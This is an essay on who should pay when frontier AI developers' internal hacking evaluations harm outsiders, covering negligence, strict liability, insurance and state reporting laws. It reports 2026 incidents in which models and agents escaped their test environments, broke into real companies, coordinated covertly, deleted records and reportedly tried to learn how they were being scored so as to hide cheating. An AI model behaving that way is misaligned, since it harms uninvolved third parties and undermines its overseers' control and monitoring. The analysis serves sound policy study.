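# Who Pays for Frontier AI Harm: Liability for Internal Evaluations, Mandatory Insurance and Public Support for Defenders

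## Internal evaluations and the incidents of 2026

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test each model before release, partly to learn whether it could help someone do serious damage and partly to decide what protections it needs. In 2026, some models broke into the computer systems of outside companies during testing. Those companies had never agreed to take part, and at least two didn't notice the break-ins until the developer told them. The developers' disclosures, which began in July, raised the question of who should pay when a developer's testing harms someone, misses a danger, or finds one that the developer fails to act on. Proposals include lawsuits, compulsory insurance and public money for the organisations that have to withstand the attacks.

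### Who runs the tests, and with what switched off

An internal evaluation is a test of a model's abilities or behaviour, run by the developer or its contractor, usually before release. The tests that went wrong in 2026 all measured hacking skill. Many such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester hides a piece of secret text, the flag, on another machine and the model has to break in and fetch it. Anthropic began with 40 of these exercises in February 2025 and has since added others, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It also hires outside firms to build and help run some of its tests, because they offer a second opinion on its models and more varied scenarios than it could build alone.

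Governments also test frontier models. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their most powerful models before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website (Fortune, 2026). In Britain, the AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models. Government tests are not internal evaluations in the sense used here, but they can go wrong in much the same way. On August 4 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers deliberately gave it access. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models also misbehaved in AISI's tests, and that the targets included real people.

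The public versions of these models come with classifiers, separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model and block prohibited work such as writing malware. Testers often switch the classifiers off. In its first notice about the July breach, OpenAI (2026) explained that it does so to estimate the most a model can do. This reasoning is sound, within limits, because a test with the classifier running measures the model and the classifier together, and a developer that underestimates what the model can do on its own may choose protections that are too weak.

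With the ordinary safeguards off, containment depends entirely on the test environment. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several. It also wrote that its ordinary safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, and OpenAI wrote in a heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its own would have detected what happened. So an effective precaution existed, and the developers had deliberately turned it off.

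They argue that the measurement required running without classifiers or monitoring. That is fair for the classifiers but less convincing for monitoring in general, because a monitor can let a model attack freely within the exercise and still halt the run when the model strays outside it. Anthropic built such a monitor after July, and paused its internal cyber evaluations only briefly while it put this and other measures in place. It is therefore hard to argue that a monitor of this kind was infeasible in the spring.

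### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a public platform where researchers share AI models and datasets. Over the weekend of July 11 and 12, 2026, agents (AI models that carry out long chains of actions without a person directing each one) broke into its production systems from inside an OpenAI hacking evaluation called ExploitGym. Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring flagged. Its staff contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement. On July 16 the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system, though the company did not know whose system it was.

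According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, its investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face on July 20, and it went public on July 21. Counting from July 11, OpenAI took eight days to notice that something was wrong and nine to recognise its own agents. Hugging Face's description of the attack was public for the last four of those days. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) reports, from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference, that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

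The best count of the agents comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack.

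These counts are good estimates but not exact, because there was so much material that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI tools they themselves call often unreliable. METR took no fee, though it accepted free computing credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could redact non-public information, but METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. A larger gap for questions of liability is that METR's remit did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response, so the only account of why OpenAI took until July 20 comes from OpenAI.

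Unsolvable tasks seem to have been one contributing cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. Many of the 198 were unintentionally impossible. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm beforehand that a challenge has a solution, since agents that cannot finish a task often start looking outside it. A court might expect this kind of precaution from a careful tester, although METR points out that it is not always easy to tell whether a task is solvable when it involves real software flaws.

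Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, but found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users download. It had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside forensic specialists. In August, OpenAI described a somewhat worse breach, in which the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform, and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI also found that its models had used four accounts on four other online services, two of them only to read what was there.

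Hugging Face's disclosure gives no monetary figure for the harm. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, describe the monetary harm as limited but insist that the cost to an uninvolved company was real. They also argue that state incident-reporting laws may not have required OpenAI to disclose anything, so much of the public record exists because a possible defendant chose to publish it. Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. California's attorney general brought the lawsuit, according to The New Republic's *California Sues AI Giant Over Rogue Bot Activity*.

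### Anthropic, Meta, Google and a shared contractor

Because of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 to look for similar cases. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. On July 27 it told the organisations it could reach, and on July 30 it told the public. The test exercises came from Irregular, an Israeli security company. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

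The known losses vary considerably. In one case, a model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In July, Anthropic judged this impact the most serious. In another, a model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the remaining case, a model compromised a company's web-facing application and stopped after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had detected anything.

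The July account was incomplete. In a later alignment assessment, Anthropic disclosed that the model in the database case had also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed and which came to light in August. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case of similar severity. Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives had already complained in a letter that the earliest incident went undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The letter counted from April, but the January incident went undetected for about seven months, which strengthens the complaint.

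Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In its later assessment, Anthropic still says that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them, but adds that the models' reasoning leaned towards treating real systems as simulated "despite considerable evidence to the contrary", and calls some of the behaviour reckless. If the cause was a badly configured machine, the question is who configured it and who should have checked, whereas a fault in the model would shift attention to how Anthropic trained it and make the contractor largely irrelevant. METR has an agreement with Anthropic to investigate independently.

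Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Its spokesperson blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in Willison's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The loss is unclear. An unnamed source told Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had changed the victim's internal systems, which would be worse than reading them, but this claim rests on that source alone. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026). The Google case has the weakest evidence of these incidents, and it would be unwise to rely on it heavily yet.

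In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, attributed the incidents to human error and time pressure. He said the fix was simple and his company made it the same day "everything happened". At best, that was the day somebody noticed the problem. Anthropic's four cases all arose in exercises from Irregular, the earliest in January, and Anthropic says neither company knew of the open connection until Anthropic's review in July. Bloomberg also counts OpenAI among the developers that disclosed incidents in tests Irregular oversaw. This is presumably separate from the Hugging Face incident, where the evaluation ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

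Anthropic said it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible, whereas Meta named its contractor. Whether a victim pursues the developer or the contractor may depend on which of them has the money.

### Harm caused, harm found, harm missed

The incidents do not all raise the same complaint against a developer, and it helps to separate three kinds of harm.

The first is harm that the test itself causes. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, for example, because OpenAI ran an evaluation without containing the agents. The developer can reduce this harm by testing more safely, but also by testing less, so the legal rule needs to be chosen carefully.

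In other cases, the developer had warning of the harm and did not prevent it. In late May 2026, a team inside OpenAI saw agents communicating through an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet when they should not have. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but by its own account the leaders who handled it did not know about the agents' message board or understand what the communication meant. They closed off the access they knew of, and the hacking evaluations resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warning signs. That description is fair, although the May signs came from training runs and their meaning is much plainer in hindsight. A clearer case would be a developer that released a model despite an evaluation showing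 that it gave usable help with making a poison.

Finally, a test can miss a danger. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its incidents. It had never tried a hacking exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within its bounds. This example is also imperfect, because the danger appeared in another test rather than while a customer was using the model. But the right question is still whether a reasonable tester would have thought of the missing exercise beforehand.

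The evidence a victim needs differs in each case. When the test itself does the damage, the victim mainly has to trace the attack to its source, which Hugging Face could not do by itself. When the developer had a warning, the proof is in the developer's own files. When the test missed the danger, there may be no such file, and the dispute is over whether the developer should have run a test that it didn't.

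### Words for who pays

Hugging Face is a third party, which here means someone harmed who is neither the developer nor its customer and who never agreed to the risk. A third party has no contract to rely on, so its claim depends on the general law of liability.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A shopkeeper who leaves spilled oil on the floor all morning has to compensate a customer who slips on it, but one who mopped it up at once probably does not. Much of the early legal comment on the OpenAI breach focused on negligence. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya observed in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so offences that require intent are a poor fit and carelessness in design or containment is the more natural charge. The firm added that the next organisation in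 OpenAI's position will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the result.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for the harm it causes, however careful it was. A demolition company that cracks a neighbour's wall with explosives pays for the wall even if it followed every rule. If strict liability applied to internal evaluations, Hugging Face would need to show that the agents were OpenAI's and what losses they caused, but not that OpenAI should have understood the signs in May.

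Neither rule helps a victim whose defendant has no money. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award, and the threat of those damages doesn't fully deter such a defendant. OpenAI could surely afford Hugging Face's repairs. Irregular, which raised $80 million in a funding round, might not be able to pay if one of its misconfigured tests let a model shut down a hospital network, and in a large enough disaster the developers might not be able to pay either.

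Liability insurance is the usual remedy. The policyholder pays a regular premium, and the insurer compensates the people the policyholder harms. But insurance creates moral hazard, a weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. A developer with full cover and a fixed premium would have less reason to pay for a second layer of containment around its tests. The effect of insurance on safety therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones and charge them accordingly.

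These ideas lie behind the three policies now under discussion. Liability rules determine who pays after harm occurs. An insurance mandate is a legal duty to hold a minimum amount of liability cover as a condition of operating, so that an insurer can pay if the developer or its contractor cannot. Public support for defenders would reduce the damage itself by helping hospitals, utilities, small firms and software maintainers keep attackers out. Hugging Face had the staff and tools to catch the intruders itself, while the two organisations that Anthropic first reached learned of their intruders from Anthropic.

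## Who is liable under present law

American law has no special rule for internal evaluations. If a model breaks into a company's systems during one, the company must rely on general rules, most of which state courts developed long before language models existed. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present. (A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which a court can award damages.) Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

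### Negligence

To win a negligence case, the victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind courts compensate.

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm normally has to take reasonable care, which sometimes includes guarding against other people's crimes. In 2008, for instance, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that an organisation that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against a thief killing someone with it. A developer that gives hacking tasks to a model with its safeguards off creates the risk itself, so if the harm is physical, the developer's duty should be easier to establish than the duty in the anthrax case.

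The developer breached its duty if it took less care than a reasonably careful developer would have. The companies' own accounts would greatly help victims prove this. OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet in May, and Anthropic has since built a monitor that might have stopped its own incidents. Victims may not always need such documents. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that a court can infer fault when an autonomous car runs a red light, without examining the car's data. A court could arguably do the same when an AI agent gets into a stranger's database. The developer's best argument is that the field has no settled standard of containment yet, but each published incident weakens that argument.

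To prove causation, the victim must show that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the loss. If Hugging Face claims that OpenAI should have run a better monitor, it must show that the monitor would probably have stopped the agents in time. This should be manageable when the test itself did the damage, since the attack left records. It is much harder when the claim is that the developer should have run a test but didn't.

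The last requirement, a recognised injury, may be the most serious obstacle for the victims of 2026. Negligence law protects bodies and property far more fully than money. If a careless driver hits a delivery van, the van's owner can recover the repair bill and the income lost while the van is off the road, because the lost income follows from damage to the owner's property. But a shop that loses sales because its delivery never arrived has suffered what lawyers call pure economic loss, and usually recovers nothing.

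The US Supreme Court applied this rule in *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), where a dry dock's carelessness put a steamship out of use. The company that had hired the ship could not recover its losses from the dock. The usual justification is that financial losses spread from one business to the next, so a single careless act could bring claims from thousands of strangers. California's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2019 when it rejected claims from local businesses that had lost trade during a long gas leak near Los Angeles.

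A court would have to decide whether the agents damaged Hugging Face's property or only cost it money. The agents ran code on its servers, and Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, which looks like property damage. The cost of replacing stolen credentials is harder to classify, because a stolen password still works. Courts disagree about when lost or altered data counts as damaged property. The company whose records Anthropic's model deleted probably has a better claim than one whose records a model only read. A customer of either company who lost a day's work would probably recover nothing.

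The rule can leave a victim with no claim. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a stranger because its developer was careless. A human salesman who did the same would have committed a tort. Because the model is not a legal person and the developer's carelessness caused only a financial loss, the stranger cannot recover from either unless courts extend the duty of care.

### Computer-crime statutes

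The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, looks more promising for a company with financial losses. It allows victims to sue, and the losses that count include the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring the system, both of which Hugging Face paid for.

The Act is hard to apply here because its unauthorised-access offences require intentional access to a computer, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Mishcon de Reya concluded that the Act would probably cover the agents' actions if a human had performed them, but that its application is unclear without a human operator. The firm sees a similar problem in Britain, where the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 also requires intent to secure unauthorised access.

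Speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October 2026 noted that some criminal statutes require only recklessness, but they warned against assuming that a developer has criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Under the federal Act, recklessness about the damage can be enough, but only if the intrusion was intentional. The Act also rules out civil suits over negligently designed software, a claim close to the one a victim of a badly contained test would make.

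The agents themselves arguably had the necessary intention. Ramakrishnan thinks an AI agent that pursues goals can have an intention in the sense that matters to tort law, whether or not it is conscious. But a prosecutor would have to attribute that intention to the company, and criminal courts normally look to the intentions of a company's human staff. A developer that repeated a test knowing the agents would almost certainly get out again would be at much greater risk of criminal liability, because a person would have chosen to run it.

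These statutes are even less useful against a developer whose released model helps a criminal. The criminal has the required intent, whereas the developer may have been careless about a danger it found beforehand, or may not have known about the danger at all.

### Products liability and the European directive

Products liability requires the maker or seller of a defective product to pay for injuries it causes, sometimes without proof of carelessness. It applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. A developer that runs an unreleased model on its own machines has not sold or distributed it, so Ramakrishnan concludes that products liability does not cover harm from internal use. Lending the model to an outside tester would not change this. OpenAI had already released one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, so a claimant could argue that products liability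 applies to that model. But the copies that caused the harm were running in OpenAI's own test, without the public version's safeguards.

The rule is more useful when the harm comes from a released model, whether or not the developer's tests found the danger. Even then, courts have not settled whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was one. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling. In 2023, a California trial court held that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

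Products liability is also a poor fit for complaints about testing. In a design-defect case, a California jury weighs the product's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. This works for a complaint that the developer instructed a model to please its users at all costs. But if the complaint is that the developer tested the model too little before releasing it, the jury needs to judge the developer's conduct, which it can do directly under negligence.

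The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Claimants do not have to prove carelessness, and a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. Someone injured by a danger that a developer's tests had found could benefit more from access to the developer's files than from not having to prove carelessness.

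Even leaving aside its start date, the directive does little for the victims of 2026. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes professional data and property that the owner uses exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not claim under it, and a company in the same position would have to rely on a member state's ordinary fault rules.

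It also generally does not cover unreleased models. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. "Putting into service" means a first use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. One might argue that a developer puts a model into service when it runs a pre-release test in a European office, but that stretches the phrase, and the argument fails altogether if the test is run in California.

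### Why a model is not an employee

Employers are liable for torts their employees commit at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. This is vicarious liability, and some scholars want to extend it to AI systems. Under present law, however, AI systems are not comparable to employees, who are legal persons, can commit torts and have agreed to act for their employers. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that such a relationship requires both sides to agree, and argue that current AI agents cannot enter into one.

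If a court accepted the comparison, OpenAI might lose. An employer can avoid liability when an employee acts independently and serves no purpose of the employer's. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to get results in the test OpenAI had given them, like a salesman who steals a rival's customer list to meet his target. But vicarious liability would be a poor guide to found and missed harm. A model can give a dangerous answer without doing anything we would call careless, because the developer gave it bad information or failed to monitor how people used it. The developer is then at fault, and ordinary negligence law already covers that fault.

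California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore could not defeat a Californian claim by pointing out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The victim still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else was partly to blame. The warning signs in May would make the first of these arguments difficult for OpenAI.

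### When a published warning comes true

Suppose a developer tests a new model and finds that it gives a moderately skilled criminal real help in breaking into hospital networks. The developer publishes this result in its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, and releases the model with a filter meant to block such requests. Eight months later, a criminal gets past the filter and shuts down a hospital. A patient dies because the ambulance has to go to another hospital.

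The patient's family could use the system card to prove that the developer foresaw this kind of harm, but the card would not prove that releasing the model was unreasonable. The developer would argue that it measured the risk, disclosed it and added a filter, and that the same model helps hospitals find and fix their weaknesses. The case would then depend on details that a system card may not contain, such as how often the filter failed in testing and whether anyone inside the company had asked for a delay.

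Publishing the warning would not excuse the developer, since the patient never read it and could not have acted on it. To prove causation, the family would have to show that the criminal could not have committed the crime without the model, or at least that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him. Some courts also limit liability for a third party's crime for policy reasons.

The family might add a products liability claim, since the developer had sold access to the model. That claim could fail if the court asks what the customer expected of the product instead of what the patient was entitled to expect. A federal appeals court took this approach in 1998. It rejected a claim against a manufacturer whose fertiliser someone had made into a weapon, because the fertiliser was at least as safe as a farmer would expect.

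If nobody had died, the result would depend on the type of loss. The hospital could claim for damaged equipment and the resulting lost income, but a clinic across town that lost referrals for a week probably could not claim for its loss.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the test that nobody ran

The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week before releasing GPT-4o, the model he had been using.

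OpenAI denies the allegations. In its response, it blamed the death, to the extent that anything caused it, on Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. In its formal answer of November 2025, it alleged that he had a pre-existing mental illness. In late 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed the case among the suits against OpenAI. The claim about the week of testing remains an allegation.

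If the parents proved it, a jury could well find that OpenAI had been careless. The parents would still need to show that fuller testing would have revealed the problem and that OpenAI would then have delayed or changed the model. It is difficult to prove what a test would have found when nobody ran it, and Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, regards this as a major weakness of negligence as applied to AI.

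Ramakrishnan thinks Weil overstates the difficulty, because courts often require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not turn back for a crew member who had gone overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, yet the court awarded full damages. Other courts have allowed juries to infer causation when the defendant's carelessness increased the risk of the kind of accident that happened.

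I find this persuasive for a developer that skipped a test its own staff had planned.

A negligence claim is weaker against a developer that failed to think of a new test, such as the combined exercise that Anthropic admits it never tried. The rule limiting claims for pure economic loss would apply to most companies suing over a missed hacking ability, but not to a family suing over a death.

### Developer, contractor, host and victim

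When several parties contribute to the same harm, a court can divide responsibility among them. In Anthropic's incidents, a court could find that the contractor, Irregular, was careless in leaving the connection open and that Anthropic was careless in not checking.

A company that hires an independent contractor is not usually liable for the contractor's negligence. Gabison and Xian note that courts look at the contract and at how much control the hiring company exercised to decide whether someone was really a contractor. This rule gives Meta a legal reason to name Irregular, but its protection would be limited. A developer has its own duty to choose a competent tester and supervise the work, and the model that did the damage was Meta's. American courts also often hold the hiring company liable for a contractor's negligence when the work is unusually dangerous, and hacking exercises with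 the safeguards off might qualify.

Irregular would have trouble defending itself, since its chief executive has publicly blamed human error and time pressure. Ramakrishnan sees a strong case for holding commercial testing firms liable alongside the developer when the firms' failures are serious enough. He also suggests that the law might hold parties other than the developer liable only for something worse than ordinary negligence, and might exempt non-profit testers entirely. Testers cannot count on either limit today, because both are only suggestions for courts.

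A cloud host that merely rents out computers is a less likely defendant. But a host that keeps supplying them despite strong evidence that a customer's model is regularly harming people might be liable for its own recklessness or, in some cases, for aiding the wrongdoing. This question may not arise for the Hugging Face evaluation, because OpenAI ran it on its own infrastructure.

Victims must also take reasonable care to protect themselves. If Hugging Face had ignored a known weakness for months, a Californian jury could reduce its damages by its share of the fault. Failing to notice an intruder is not necessarily careless, particularly for a small company facing a frontier model. Mishcon de Reya recounts that when Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the providers' safety filters blocked its requests. A developer would find it hard to blame Hugging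 Face for responding slowly if the developer's own filters had contributed to the delay.

Contracts can shift the cost of liability between the companies that sign them, but they cannot take away the claim of a hospital that did not sign. Irregular might agree to indemnify a developer, which means reimbursing what the developer has to pay, or the developer might agree to cap what it can recover from Irregular. National Law Review advises companies to examine these clauses closely, because responsibility is divided when a developer, an evaluation vendor and a customer each control part of a system.

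Suppose the hospital proves $10 million in economic losses, and a jury assigns 40% of the fault to the developer and 60% to the contractor. In California, the hospital can collect the whole $10 million from the developer. The developer can then demand reimbursement under the indemnity in its contract, but if the contractor has only $3 million, the developer bears the remaining $7 million.

### Why the reporting laws may not have applied

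A victim cannot sue an attacker it cannot identify. New state reporting requirements for frontier AI might help. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and they define the term identically. New York's act does not take effect until January 2027. Arnold and Llerena's doubt about whether these laws covered the Hugging Face breach concerns that shared definition.

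Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The breach caused no such harm. The fourth covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

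Each of these conditions is open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may only have used every available means to complete the task. OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure hacking ability, not deception, so the exception for deliberate tests arguably does not apply. Arnold and Llerena consider the requirement of catastrophic risk the hardest to meet, because the financial harm was limited and no one was injured.

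They were writing in July, before the longer investigations appeared. At the October panel, Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the agents had looked for information about how OpenAI was scoring them because they feared the company would detect their cheating. If he is right, deception is easier to establish than it seemed in July. The coordination among hundreds of agents also makes the catastrophic-risk condition less far-fetched, though still debatable.

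A report might not have helped Hugging Face much anyway, because the laws require little more than the date and a short summary, and some restrict what states can share from developers' assessments of their internal models. Arnold and Llerena would prefer to make developers report unexpected or dangerous behaviour before it causes serious harm, and to let officials demand the details.

### Investigations and lawsuits

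Public officials have other ways to get those details. On August 3, 2026, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face attack (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Such a request does not accuse the company of breaking a particular law, but it makes it much harder for the company to explain a missing file later.

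California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as saying that developers have a legal responsibility not to carry out cyberattacks, both during testing and after release. He had not yet decided whether OpenAI had breached that responsibility, so the California lawsuit that The New Republic reported would have to come later.

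The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

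Consumer-protection law does not easily apply to Hugging Face, which was not harmed as OpenAI's customer. It applies more easily if a developer's own tests contradicted its public description of its safeguards. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC has asked for marketing materials as well as safety records, which is consistent with that theory. Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before news of the subpoenas.

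Other official actions began before the breach and concern released chatbots. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they knowingly released an unsafe product and ignored warnings, an allegation of found harm. The same month, a coalition of 42 attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI over its business practices and their effect on users (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*).

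On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more private negligence suits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In another October case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers cite OpenAI's published rules for its models, which prohibit reproducing copyrighted text but treat medical advice more leniently. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection she needed. OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint in court.

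None of these private suits arises from an internal evaluation, but some concern third parties in the sense used here. One was a mother in Connecticut whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT, and another was a man who died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. If those cases reach judgment, the courts will have to decide what a developer owes to people who never used its model.

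## The case for liability without fault

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston argues that frontier developers should pay for the harm their models cause even when nobody was careless. He reasons that training and releasing these models puts strangers at risk, while the developer keeps the revenue. Economists call a cost imposed on others a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge it to whoever creates it.

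Negligence charges only part of it. If the developer took every known precaution and the model still did damage, the victim bears the loss. Weil expects this to happen often, because nobody yet knows how to make a very capable model reliably safe. The one precaution certain to work would be not to build or release the model, and according to his summary of the argument, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, present law does not treat that as a reasonable precaution. (Ramakrishnan disagrees, and thinks a court can find the decision to proceed negligent in itself.)

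Suppose a hacking test is worth $5 million to a developer but, even after every known precaution, has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $10 million, twice what the test is worth. Under a negligence rule, a developer that expects a court to find it careful will run the test anyway, because it expects to pay nothing. Under strict liability it expects to pay $10 million, so it will cancel the test or look for a safer way to run it.

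Weil gives the search for safer methods as much weight as the cancelled test. Under negligence, a developer benefits in court from adopting well-established precautions but gains little from inventing better ones. Under strict liability, it saves money whenever a new precaution prevents an accident. This is a good argument in a field as young as AI agent containment, where the established precautions may not be very effective.

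The incidents of 2026 don't support Weil's argument well, though. Anthropic says that proper isolation would have prevented its own, and OpenAI had warning signs in May, so a court applying a negligence standard would find plenty of fault. His argument applies better to a later case in which the developer has isolated the test, installed a monitor and checked the contractor's work, and a model still escapes.

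### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities that stay dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example. Eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argued in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) that advanced AI belongs in the same category. He bases his argument on the developers' own statements that their models are rapidly getting better at breaking into computers and that any safeguards will be imperfect.

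Courts often consult the Restatements, the American Law Institute's summaries of the common law, for the elements of the doctrine. Under the Third Restatement, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Many states still follow the older Second Restatement, under which courts weigh six factors. These overlap with the Third Restatement's two conditions but also include whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

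When a developer runs an internal evaluation that gives hacking tasks to a new model with its safeguards off, foreseeability is easy to establish, because after July 2026 no frontier developer can claim to be surprised when a model leaves its test environment.

Whether the risk is "highly significant" depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it could be. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. The rate per run is low, but a developer making hundreds of thousands of runs should expect several escapes. None of the known escapes injured anyone. A court would have to decide how much weight to give the harm a more capable model might have done to a hospital or a power company.

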